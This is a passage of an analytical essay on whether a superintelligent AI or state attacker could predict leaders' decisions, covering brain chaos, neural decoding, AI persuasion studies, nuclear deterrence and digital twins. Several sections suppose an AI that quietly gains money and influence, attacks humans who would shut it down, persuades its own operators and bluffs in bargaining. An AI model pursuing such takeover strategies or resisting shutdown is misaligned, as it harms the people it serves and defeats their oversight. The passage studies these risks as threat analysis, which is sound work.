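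The evidence for chaos is weakest for the whole brain, which matters most here. Researchers record its activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG), in which each electrode on the scalp picks up the combined signal of millions of neurons. They disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or just noise. AI Impacts treats seizures as a clear case of chaos but calls the whole-brain result "somewhat ambiguous", and admits that its overall answer is less clear than it had hoped.

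It nevertheless concludes that completely predicting a human brain is impossible. That is probably right, but it rules out only complete prediction. AI Impacts itself says that people can predict some human behaviour long in advance. An attacker wants to predict one decision, and an irregular EEG trace doesn't show how much any decision depends on the irregular activity.

### What neuroscientists have established

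*Is there chaos in the brain?* (Korn and Faure, 2003), the review that AI Impacts mostly follows, is more cautious. It says that researchers have unambiguously demonstrated chaos only in nerve fibres, single cells, pairs of coupled neurons and small circuits, and even there only in a few favourable cases. Seizures aren't on that list. The standard measures of chaos become less reliable at higher levels of the brain, which involve many more variables.

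Later papers haven't removed the doubt. *Modeling Brain Resonance Phenomena Using a Neural Mass Model* describes even the evidence of chaos from epilepsy as controversial, because scalp recordings add up the activity of 10⁵ to 10⁹ neurons, and chaos in such a signal is hard to tell from randomness. According to *A new description of epileptic seizures based on dynamic analysis*, some researchers think the brain's irregular signals are random, and it remains hard to prove convincingly that they aren't.

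An experiment that Korn and Faure describe shows why chaos in single cells needn't spread. Lobsters have a small circuit of neurons that produces a steady rhythm. Experimenters disabled the circuit's main pacemaker cell and used drugs to block the connections between the other neurons, which then fired irregularly. When they wired in an electronic neuron to replace the pacemaker, a regular rhythm returned immediately. Korn and Faure report a suggestion that evolution favours chaotic neurons because they can switch quickly between patterns, and that the larger network suppresses the chaos, mostly through connections that inhibit firing.

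The cortex, which is more important for human decisions, does amplify small disturbances. Michael London and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons in the part of the rat cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They estimated that one extra spike (an electrical impulse) in a neuron causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. *Asynchronous Rate Chaos in Spiking Neuronal Circuits*, a later modelling paper, also notes that misplacing even one spike markedly changes when later spikes occur.

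London and colleagues also concluded that if the timing of spikes is this noisy, the cortex can't rely on it much and probably carries information mainly in how often neurons fire. This weakens the chaos argument, because a predictor might then need only firing rates and could ignore the exact timing that chaos makes unpredictable.

Experiments also provide some evidence of how large a disturbance must be to affect behaviour. Henry Dalgleish and colleagues (2020) used light to activate chosen neurons in mice trained to respond when they felt the stimulation. The mice needed about 14 activated neurons to detect it, and nearby neurons became less active, which partly cancelled the disturbance. In earlier work by Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht, rats could sometimes detect the stimulation of a single neuron, but the effect was weak. So one stray spike may alter thousands of later spikes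 and still rarely change what the animal does.

### Aaronson's argument from quantum copying

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether any physically possible machine could scan a person without destroying them and then predict their choices, or at least give reliable odds. One obstacle is the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, by which no process can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. Measuring the state gives only part of the information and disturbs the rest. If a person's choices depend on such states, a scan can't collect everything needed to predict them.

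Aaronson looks for a source of "Knightian" uncertainty (after the economist Frank Knight), where nobody can know even the probabilities. Ordinary quantum randomness doesn't qualify. Nobody can say when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the odds very precisely, and precise odds may be all an attacker wants. He speculates that some quantum states have survived unmeasured from the early universe, for instance in the photons of the cosmic background radiation. If one of these "freebits" reached a brain, chaos might amplify its effect until it tipped a decision, and no earlier measurement could have supplied the odds.

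Aaronson presents this as a speculative picture that future evidence might refute, and nobody has shown that freebits influence decisions. The no-cloning theorem is secure, but it rules out copying the exact quantum state of a laptop as well as a brain. People can still copy a laptop's files because the files depend only on the bits. The theorem would stop an attacker from predicting a president only if her decisions depended on details of her brain's quantum state, and AI Impacts couldn't establish that they do.

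The freebits would also have to affect the choices that matter to the attack. If they change only choices that were already almost evenly balanced, an attacker could still predict all the others.

### From unpredictable neurons to unpredictable decisions

Decisions involve many neurons, and averaging removes much of their noise. If 10,000 neurons fluctuate independently, their average fluctuates only a hundredth as much as each one. Real neurons aren't completely independent, though the correlations in the cortex are very weak. Even with a correlation of only 0.01 between every pair, the average fluctuates at least a tenth as much as a single neuron, no matter how many neurons are averaged.

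Some noise therefore remains, and its effect depends on how far the person already leans one way. Suppose that a leader's inclination to retaliate is a fixed amount plus random noise, and that she retaliates if the total is above zero. With the lean measured in standard deviations of the noise (and the noise following a bell curve), the chances are:

| How far she leans against retaliating | Chance that she retaliates anyway |
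| --- | --- |
| 0 (evenly balanced) | 50% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |

Her neurons are equally noisy in every row. An attacker willing to accept a 1% risk of retaliation could act if she leaned against retaliating by about 2.33 or more. If she were evenly balanced and the noise was unpredictable, no amount of intelligence could bring the risk below 50%. This is a toy model, since nobody knows how to measure a president's inclinations in these units, but it shows why noise may change a finely balanced choice but is unlikely to change one she is strongly disposed to make.

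Turbulent fluids are also chaotic. Aurell and colleagues point out that forecasters can typically predict the weather about ten days ahead in temperate regions, although nobody can predict the wind at a street corner from one moment to the next. How far ahead large features can be predicted may have no relation to the Lyapunov exponent, which describes only the growth of the smallest errors. In their analysis of turbulence, an error ten times as large takes a hundred times as long to grow by the same factor. Nobody knows whether the brain behaves similarly. If it does, we can't infer how long a leader's attitude to war will last from the fact that errors double in 5 milliseconds in a few brainstem cells.

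In a long crisis, the attacker also has to predict the events the leader will react to. AI Impacts notes that a person's surroundings may be chaotic, which could make her decisions uncertain even if the noise inside her brain averaged out.

### Whether odds would be enough

Most replies to the chaos argument accept the physics and deny that it matters. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* thought it crazy to expect exact forecasts of a person's thoughts days ahead, but also argued that chaos can't do anything useful for a brain that a random-number generator couldn't do. The comment is about building AI, but the idea also applies to prediction. An attacker could replace the unpredictable noise in its model with random numbers, run the model 10,000 times and count how often the simulated leader retaliates. If she retaliates in 40 runs, the estimated risk is 0.4%. If the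 model is accurate, that is low enough for an attacker who will accept a 1% risk.

Beyond about ten days, weather simulations do worse than historical averages for the same place, so forecasters rely on odds instead. AI Impacts suggests that people may be similar, and that beyond a very short horizon, rules of thumb about how someone tends to behave could predict her actions better than a simulation of all her neurons. This is a serious objection to predicting people by emulating their brains, but a much weaker one to using models that learn from behaviour.

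A forecaster can rely on past frequencies only if the odds stay constant. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* describes two ways this can fail in chaotic systems: the odds may change unpredictably over time, or the system may have several distinct modes, with a tiny difference at the start determining which one it enters. AI Impacts reports that chaos in the nervous system often has both properties, though it makes no strong claim about whether the odds for a whole person shift this way.

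Suppose a leader has a 0.1% chance of retaliating if she is in a resigned mood when attacked, and a 90% chance if she is in a defiant one. If the attacker can't predict her mood any better than a coin toss, the risk of retaliation is about 45%. An attacker who knows the exact odds for each mood might therefore still have good reason to hold back.

The forum post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects more broadly that arguments from chaos prove too much, because they would apply equally to humans, who get a great deal done in a chaotic world. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes a superintelligence harmless, but it doesn't help an attacker whose plan depends on predicting one particular decision.

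### Reading a choice from the brain before it is made

In several experiments, researchers have predicted people's choices from brain activity. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) put 14 volunteers in a brain scanner and asked them to press a button with their left or right index finger whenever they felt the urge. A letter on a screen changed every half-second, and the volunteers reported which one they had seen when they became aware of deciding. A pattern-recognition program predicted which button they would press from activity up to 7 seconds before that moment (perhaps 10, because the scanner's signal lags behind the neurons). It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Soon and other colleagues (2013) got similar accuracy up to 4 seconds ahead when people chose between adding and subtracting.

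Recordings from inside the skull give better predictions. Itzhak Fried and colleagues (2011) studied 12 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Using the activity of 256 neurons in a region that helps prepare movements, they could predict a patient's decision to move with more than 80% accuracy, 0.7 seconds before the patient was aware of making it. But they mainly predicted when someone would act, and an attacker would also want to know what a leader will choose.

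Uri Maoz and colleagues (2012) studied a situation closer to an attacker's, in which patients tried to outguess an opponent. After a countdown, each patient raised one hand and won money if it differed from the opponent's. Half a second before the signal to move, a live system predicted the hand with 68% accuracy in two patients. An improved version reached 83% on recordings from seven patients, or 92% when its least certain predictions, about 30% of trials, were excluded.

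Skipping uncertain trials is like an attacker waiting for an unusually firm prediction, and it raises accuracy substantially. But if the two responses were equally likely and the errors fell equally on both, a system with 92% accuracy would leave a risk of 8%, far above a threshold of 1%. Soon's 60% accuracy would leave a risk of 40%. That level of accuracy doesn't require a scanner. Aaronson wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next from their previous presses alone, and it was right about 70% of the time.

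Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2012) suggest that when people have no particular reason to move now rather than later, random fluctuations in brain activity may push them over the threshold for moving. A decoder that detects such a fluctuation as it builds would do better than chance even though the brain has not yet decided. The experiments above therefore don't necessarily show that the brain has decided before the person knows about it. Consistent with this, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) found that people could still cancel a movement after a computer had predicted it from their brain waves and told them to stop, as long as the stop signal came at least 200 milliseconds before the movement began.

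Important decisions may also involve different brain activity from arbitrary ones. Maoz and colleagues (2019) had volunteers choose between two charities. In some trials the choice determined which charity could receive a $1,000 donation, and in others both would receive the same amount whatever the volunteer chose. The readiness potential, a build-up of brain activity that typically precedes spontaneous movements, appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent, or nearly so, before the consequential ones. Decoders trained on arbitrary button presses may therefore be of little use for predicting decisions about war.

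More recent decoders can extract much richer information, but they need the person's cooperation. Jerry Tang and colleagues (2023) scanned three people for about 16 hours each as they listened to stories, and trained a program to reconstruct the gist of the stories from the scans. The program did little better than chance on people it hadn't been trained on, and participants could disrupt it by thinking about something else, such as the names of animals. It also decoded only what people were hearing or imagining at the time, not what they would do next.

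Better scanners might overcome some of these problems, but not the problem of timing. Before it attacks, the attacker needs to know how the leader will respond. At that point she usually won't have started deciding, so her brain won't yet contain the activity that these experiments decode.

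## The view that an attack does not depend on predicting people

An attacker may be able to succeed without predicting a leader's decision. Many people who fear superintelligence expect it to be so strong, or so quick to adapt, that no single human decision could stop it, even one it failed to predict. Some writers on nuclear deterrence also give prediction a small role, but their reason is that it would not be enough. An attacker who knew what a leader would order would still have to worry that the leader's weapons might survive to carry out the order.

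### Overwhelming strength

An attacker who can make any response fail doesn't need to know whether the target's leaders will order one. For example, humans might all agree to switch an AI off, and then find that it also runs on machines they don't control.

Such one-sided contests fall outside Goldstein's model of war between AI and humanity, but his formulas still show how bargaining would change. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of all resources. Fighting is worth 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98% of the total, to the AI. Humans can expect only about 1% from fighting, so they would concede up to 99%. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war, but those deals would leave humans with almost nothing. The AI would gain at most one percentage point by making a deal instead of fighting, so it would have little reason to find out what humans would accept.

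An attacker that is sure to win may still need to predict its rival's decisions. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a state is almost certain to achieve its aims against any rival, from an overwhelming one, with which it could do so with almost no harm to itself. A state with only a decisive advantage might lose some of its cities while winning, so it would still care whether the rival's leaders would retaliate.

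### Plans that allow for several responses

A weaker attacker could look for a plan that works reasonably well whatever the target does. AI Impacts mentions that a pinball player can do better by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. Similarly, an attacker could avoid any plan that depends on a person making a decision that could easily go either way.

A plan that doesn't depend on predicting people usually involves a tradeoff. For example, a plan tailored to one expected response might fail 0.5% of the time if the forecast is right and 50% of the time if it is wrong, while a broader plan fails 3% of the time whatever the target does. The broader plan is safer unless the forecast is at least 95% likely to be right. An AI that expects humans to shut it down, and would therefore attack with roughly even odds of success, could use the broader plan without forecasting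 the response. A state that would attack only if the risk of failure were 1% or less would need the tailored plan and a forecast at least about 99% likely to be right.

Prediction therefore matters most to attackers with a lot to lose. A desperate attacker, or one with little at stake, can get by with a plan that is merely good. (Even a broad plan covers only the responses that the attacker thought of, and a real target may come up with others.)

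### Steering and predicting

The forum author who objected that the chaos argument proves too much also argues for changing chaotic systems instead of predicting them. The author thinks the dispute depends on how much regularity in the world humans have yet to discover. Anyone who believes that very little is left has to explain why human knowledge keeps growing, and must also rule out every way of avoiding or altering a chaotic system. For instance, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but fast enough vibration forces it upright and holds it there. Whoever shakes it doesn't need to know how it was swinging. Similarly, an attacker who cut a leader off from her forces wouldn't need to predict what she was about to order.

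In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson argue that plans rest on predictions, so intelligence becomes much less useful where chaos makes good predictions impossible. One commenter on the post adds that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it. A commenter on Heninger's pinball post argues instead that the better you can control outcomes, the less you need accurate long-range forecasts.

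Both commenters can be right, because steering requires many short forecasts rather than one long one. On Heninger's table, each bounce multiplies an error by about five. Suppose a player could nudge the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path after every bounce. The error would never exceed about half a millimetre, so the player could steer the ball indefinitely without being able to predict it more than a few bounces ahead.

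According to AI Impacts, this kind of steering works only if the corrections come faster than the errors grow and are of the same kind as the disturbances that chaos amplifies. For the weather, that would mean adjusting the inputs every day. For a brain, it could be far harder. If chaos amplifies the random motion of molecules, the attacker would have to make molecule-sized corrections inside the leader's skull more than once a second, and AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely control a brain. If the noise averages out at some larger scale, the disturbances that matter come from what the leader sees and hears, which an attacker may partly control.

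But an attacker doesn't need to steer anyone's brain if it can steer the conflict, which requires noticing setbacks in time to respond. An AI that spent months quietly gaining money and influence could drop a failing scheme and try another, provided the failure didn't alert anyone. Nuclear retaliation leaves much less time to correct a mistake. A land-based missile takes less than half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and after launch it is too late to influence the person who launched it. Steering works best in slow contests made up of small, reversible steps, so it is very poorly suited to a first strike.

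### Persuasion as a substitute for prediction

An attacker who could talk a leader out of retaliating wouldn't need to know what the leader would otherwise have done. AI Impacts doubts that a superintelligence could become arbitrarily good at persuasion. One method would be to emulate a person, try many messages on the copy, and send the real person whichever message worked, but this requires that emulation be possible. AI Impacts suspects that the limit on persuasion is fairly low and that emulating the listener isn't the way to reach it.

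*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of how current AI systems compare with skilled humans at persuasion. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people recruited online held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The chats typically lasted about 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

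| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During coaching, they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

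The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, accurate or not, strongly predicted how far people's opinions moved. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that giving an AI information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points to its persuasive effect on average.

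So persuasion can work without a detailed model of the listener, as AI Impacts suspected, although its limit is evidently above the level of the best human debaters, at least in text. Personal information helped only a little, which is mild evidence that today's systems can't exploit what they know about individuals. It is weaker evidence about a system with years of data on one leader.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The share of people who gave something was also 6 percentage points higher with the AI.

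These are big effects for a short conversation, but an average is of limited use to an attacker facing one leader. Among people who began by opposing the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. If a leader who intended to retaliate were as easy to persuade as these volunteers, more than half the risk of retaliation would remain. The average also doesn't show who will change their mind. A shift of 13 points could mean everyone moved 13 points, or that a quarter of people moved 52 points and the rest didn't move.

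Averages are much more useful to an attacker who needs the help of a crowd. If persuasion raises each person's chance of helping from 50% to 56%, and 10,000 people decide independently, about 5,600 will help, and the actual number will rarely differ from that by more than 100. An AI that wanted votes, money or public sympathy could plan around these averages without being able to predict what any one person would do.

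A leader would probably also be harder to persuade than a volunteer. Giving up part of a £1 bonus matters little, and participants had agreed to have the conversation, while a head of state in a crisis is unlikely to spend 14 minutes chatting with her adversary's AI. Changing her stated views may not change her actions, either. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate money, but found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

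The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. If an attacker persuaded a leader well before a strike, she might change her mind back before it began. It is unclear whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. This matters more when an AI is plotting against its own operators, because it may talk to them every day.

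### Uncertainty about weapons

In their 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani explain why a nuclear first strike would be unlikely to succeed. States hide some weapons at sea, keep others moving and protect others in hardened silos. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of them at about the same time, and a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

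Suppose a state has 300 separate weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average three will survive, and the chance that none does is only about 5%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need to be about 99.997% reliable against each one. Real weapons aren't independent, since everything on one submarine survives or sinks together. Correlation can make it easier to destroy them all, but it also means that one mistaken assumption could leave a whole class of weapons untouched.

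The target wouldn't sit still, either. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect every improvement in finding weapons to prompt new ways of hiding them, and many of these are cheap. A state can build decoys or move its launchers more often without having an AI as good as its rival's. (Lalwani also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who thinks AI might improve deception as much as detection.)

The attacker also couldn't rehearse. Practising against the real target could look like the start of the real attack, and a simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of systems that the target works hard to keep secret. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI knows with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to decide whether to believe this without being able to test it first. Someone who claimed to have a perfect model of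 the Chinese leadership would face the same scepticism.

People disagree about how much a few surviving weapons matter. Winter-Levy describes one camp, dominant among academics, which thinks destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. The other camp, which has long influenced American policy, sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If an attacker with an attack threshold of 1% could cut the damage from retaliation by 90%, its threshold would rise to about 9%, and it could tolerate much more doubt about what the target's leaders would do.

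Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that nuclear weapons may resist advanced AI partly because they are primitive. The first ones contained no computers, and an attacker can't directly hack a weapon that isn't connected to a network. Goldstein and Salib are less sure about the systems that transmit launch orders. They think the most common mistake people make about AI is underrating how much it could change, and the second most common is imagining an AI that can do anything.

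They also expect states that felt threatened to protect their arsenals further, perhaps by giving more people the authority to launch. An attacker would then have to predict more people, though the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch would also rise.

Prediction could still be sufficient if an attacker knew for certain that nobody on the other side would order or carry out retaliation, because then it wouldn't matter how many weapons survived. Uncertainty about the other side's capabilities becomes decisive when the attacker predicts that the leader will retaliate, or can't predict her well enough to rule it out. Both seem likely after a nuclear attack on her country. Some states also arrange retaliation in advance, which makes the leader's state of mind on the day less important.

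### Whether a large AI lead could endanger deterrence

The strongest case against relying on hidden weapons is economic. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming a nuclear rival has always been physically possible but too expensive. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out what the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s a country with a big lead in AI could use it to make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. It could then afford surveillance and missile defences on a scale its rival couldn't match.

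He also expects more accurate weapons to reduce civilian deaths from a first strike, which might weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. None of this requires the attacker to predict anyone's decisions.

Pimpale supports the cost estimate with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development make up 28% to 48% of their spending, administration 21% to 22%, and production 31% to 51%. If AI made research, development and administration free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. To make the hardware ten times cheaper, AI would also have to remove most of the production cost. Pimpale gives some reasons to expect savings there. For example, some satellite parts sell for over $100,000 but contain perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

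Even then, a tenfold saving would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Pimpale's example of a reversed ratio uses a $100,000 interceptor, which would require a hundredfold saving while the rival's costs don't change. I think he shows that a large AI lead could weaken deterrence, but the figures don't establish that it would do so by the mid-2030s.

A lot depends on whether the rival notices in time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that other states can see and respond to enormous construction projects, so those Pimpale describes would give some warning. They worry more about a sudden improvement in how well a state analyses intelligence it already collects, because other states might not know it had happened. For a while, the attacker might have an advantage that its target had done nothing to counter.

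Pimpale thinks a state that saw the danger coming could build more weapons, sabotage its rival's AI projects or seek a treaty. He isn't optimistic about any of these. The leading country could outbuild a poorer rival, sabotage might start a war, and a country on course for nuclear dominance would have little reason to give up its lead in a treaty. He also expects trouble before anyone can carry out a disarming strike, because states that fear one will give their leaders less time to decide and may plan to launch before incoming weapons land.

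### Which way better information pushes

In deterrence theory, uncertainty discourages attacks, but in bargaining theory it helps to cause wars. A superintelligence that could predict its opponents' decisions might therefore make war either more or less likely.

Predicting people accurately can help prevent a war. In one hypothetical case, humans and an AI disagree over resources, and a war would destroy 20% of them. The humans are determined to fight hard, and they know that this leaves the AI with only a 30% chance of winning. The AI thinks they are bluffing and puts its chances at 60%. It will therefore accept no less than 0.6 × 0.8, or 48% of the total, but the humans will concede no more than 44%, so they go to war. If the AI could see that the humans were not bluffing, it would settle for anything above 24%, and a deal would be easy to find.

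But the ability to predict an opponent is also a military advantage, and the humans may not know that the AI has it. Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of winning if it can predict their moves and a 20% chance if it can't. The humans think the two cases are equally likely, so they put its overall chance at 50%. The AI can in fact predict them, and it proposes to take 70% of the resources. The humans refuse, because they would keep only 30%, and they expect 40% from fighting (a 50% chance of winning the 80% of resources that would be left after a war). Fighting is really worth only 16% to them and 64% to the AI, so the deal would have been better than war for both sides.

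Telling the humans about the ability wouldn't help, because an AI without it would also benefit from claiming to have it. A demonstration might convince them, but they would also learn from it to hide their plans. Goldstein expects bluffing to be especially effective between AIs and humans because humans start out so unsure of what AI systems can do.

The safe offer for the humans is 64%, which the AI would accept whether it was stronger or weaker, leaving them 36%. If they offered 16% instead, only the weaker AI would accept. They would then have an even chance of keeping 84% or fighting a losing war worth 16% to them, for an average of 50%. Humans who cared only about the average would make the low offer and accept the risk of war. With these odds, the safe offer becomes the better choice once a war would destroy more than 37.5% of the total, because the stronger AI would then accept less.

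These examples assume that war would harm the AI even if it won. If it can read its opponents well enough to find moments when they won't respond effectively, it can choose wars that do it very little harm. It then has hardly anything to gain from a deal, and uncertainty about the target's response no longer restrains it. Whether good information leads to settlement or attack therefore depends partly on whether the AI learns that its opponents would fight back hard, which gives it a reason to bargain, or that they would give in, which gives it a reason to attack or at least demand more.

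The same problem arises in confrontations short of war. Winter-Levy says that contests between nuclear powers depend less on who has more weapons than on who is willing to run the greater risk. The United States has about fifteen times Russia's economic output, but it can't push Russia very far on matters its leaders care enough about. Delaney notes that a threat can work even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. For example, it is unclear what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the possibility probably makes Russia more cautious.

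A state that could predict how much its rival would tolerate could repeatedly go right up to that limit. It would be less likely to start a war by misjudging its rival, and the rival would lose any protection it got from being unpredictable.

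## How well individuals' choices have been predicted so far

There are no past decisions about nuclear retaliation to test predictions on, so the evidence comes from how well researchers have predicted ordinary people's movements, school grades, survey answers and choices in small games.

### Where people go

The best-known figure comes from Song et al. (2010), who used three months of mobile phone billing records for 50,000 people. The records show the nearest tower each time someone used their phone. Song et al. dropped the 5,000 people with the patchiest records and estimated the entropy of everyone else's hourly movements. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain someone's next location is to an observer who knows their past pattern. For a typical person it was 0.8 bits, so an ideal observer would be about as unsure as someone guessing between 2^0.8 = 1.74 equally likely places. If people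 moved at random among the places they visited, the observer would be guessing between about 64 places.

A result called Fano's inequality converts entropy into the highest share of correct guesses, P, that any algorithm could achieve. For someone who moves among N places with entropy S,

S = H(P) + (1 − P) × log₂(N − 1)

where H(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event that has probability P. With N = 64 and P = 0.93, the right-hand side is about 0.37 + 0.42, close to the measured 0.8. The limit is therefore about 93%.

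Song et al. studied only location, to within about three square kilometres, and didn't try to make actual predictions, but a Northeastern University press release, *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010), presented their result as a claim about behaviour in general. They did find that people were in the place they most often visited at that hour of the week about 70% of the time. The figure was around 90% at night, when most people are at home, and lowest around lunchtime and in the early evening.

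*Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, which used precise location data on more than 400 people, found that trips to new places and to places visited only once were key limits on how accurately people's movements could be predicted. Past movements predict routine behavior well, but a leader whose country has just been attacked is far outside her routine.

### How children do at school

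Longer-range predictions have been much less accurate. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families that researchers had followed since a child's birth around 2000. One outcome was the child's average school grade at age 15. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child from birth to age 9, and the age-15 grades of 2,121 children to learn from.

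*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entry predicted children's grades with an R² of 0.19, so its squared error was 19% smaller than if it had predicted the average grade for every child. Its typical error was only about 10% smaller, since √0.81 = 0.9.

A high percentage of correct predictions can hide results like this. Eviction was another outcome, and *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that only 6% of the families in the training data had experienced it. A team could have been right about 94% of the time by predicting that nobody would be evicted.

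Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the algorithms had missed. One girl's grades fell after her father died and her mother became depressed. A boy called Charles averaged 1.75 out of 4 when the best algorithm had predicted 3.15, because he spent that term taking online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother made him work upstairs. These events happened after the last data available to the algorithms, so no analysis of that data could have revealed them. An attacker would usually need to predict hours or weeks ahead rather than six years. That leaves less time for surprises, though a crisis may produce them faster.

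### What an 85% score means

Language models can try to predict someone's answer to almost any question. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interview each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model each person's transcript and told it to answer questions as that person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as they matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. Because people didn't always repeat their own answers, the model got less than 85% of the answers right.

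Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again and gave the same answer 81.25% of the time. The model matched their original answers 68.85% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the model's score by the participants' own:

68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

When asked the same 177 questions again, a typical participant repeated about 144 answers. The model matched about 122 of the participant's answers, which is 85% of 144, and got the other 55 wrong. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that 85% is not the raw rate of agreement, and that the test was deliberately limited to questionnaires and set tasks, which capture only a narrow part of a person's identity.

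The division is meant to allow for the *noise ceiling*, the best accuracy any predictor can reach given how often people contradict their own earlier answers. Without it, answers that people picked more or less at random would unfairly lower a model's score.

The retest rate is only a rough guide to this ceiling. Suppose that someone says yes to a question nine times in ten and no the rest of the time, at random. Any two of her answers agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but a predictor that always says "yes" is right 90% of the time. Dividing 90 by 82 would give it an accuracy of 110%. The true ceiling can therefore be well above the retest rate. (It can also be lower, if people remember what they said the first time and repeat it.)

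The raw score matters more to an attacker than the ratio. If a leader retaliates when the model predicted she wouldn't, it doesn't help the attacker that she might have decided differently two weeks earlier.

### Digital twins of volunteers

In 2026, Park and colleagues revised their study of simulated people, or digital twins. They used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and also gave it the participants' answers to other survey questions. The twins predicted 72.8% of answers correctly. A model given only basic demographic facts got 60.4% right, and always choosing the most common answer got 59.3%. When asked again, participants repeated their answers 79.5% of the time, so the twins closed about two-thirds of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5%.

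With only the interviews, the new model scored 69.4%, barely above the 68.85% that the much older GPT-4o scored in the original study. This comparison is rough because the retest rate also differs between the two versions, but it suggests that extra information about each person helped more than a better model did. Extra information also had diminishing returns, since the score fell by only 2.3 points when Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview at random.

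In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to hundreds of questions about personality, abilities and economic preferences. They tested the twins mainly on classic experiments about biases in judgment. The twins scored 71.72% at matching the participants' answers, which is 88% of the 81.72% the participants scored at matching their own answers when retested. But random guessing would have scored 59.17%, because the scoring gives partial credit for near misses, so the twins covered only 56% of the distance from random guessing to the retest score.

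The same group then ran a much harder test. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job. To see how much the personal information was worth, they also tested models that had less of it:

| What the predictor knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
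| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (language model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range. If someone chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the twin scores 0.833. The correlation measures how well the twins capture differences between people, and a correlation of 1 means they capture the relative differences perfectly.

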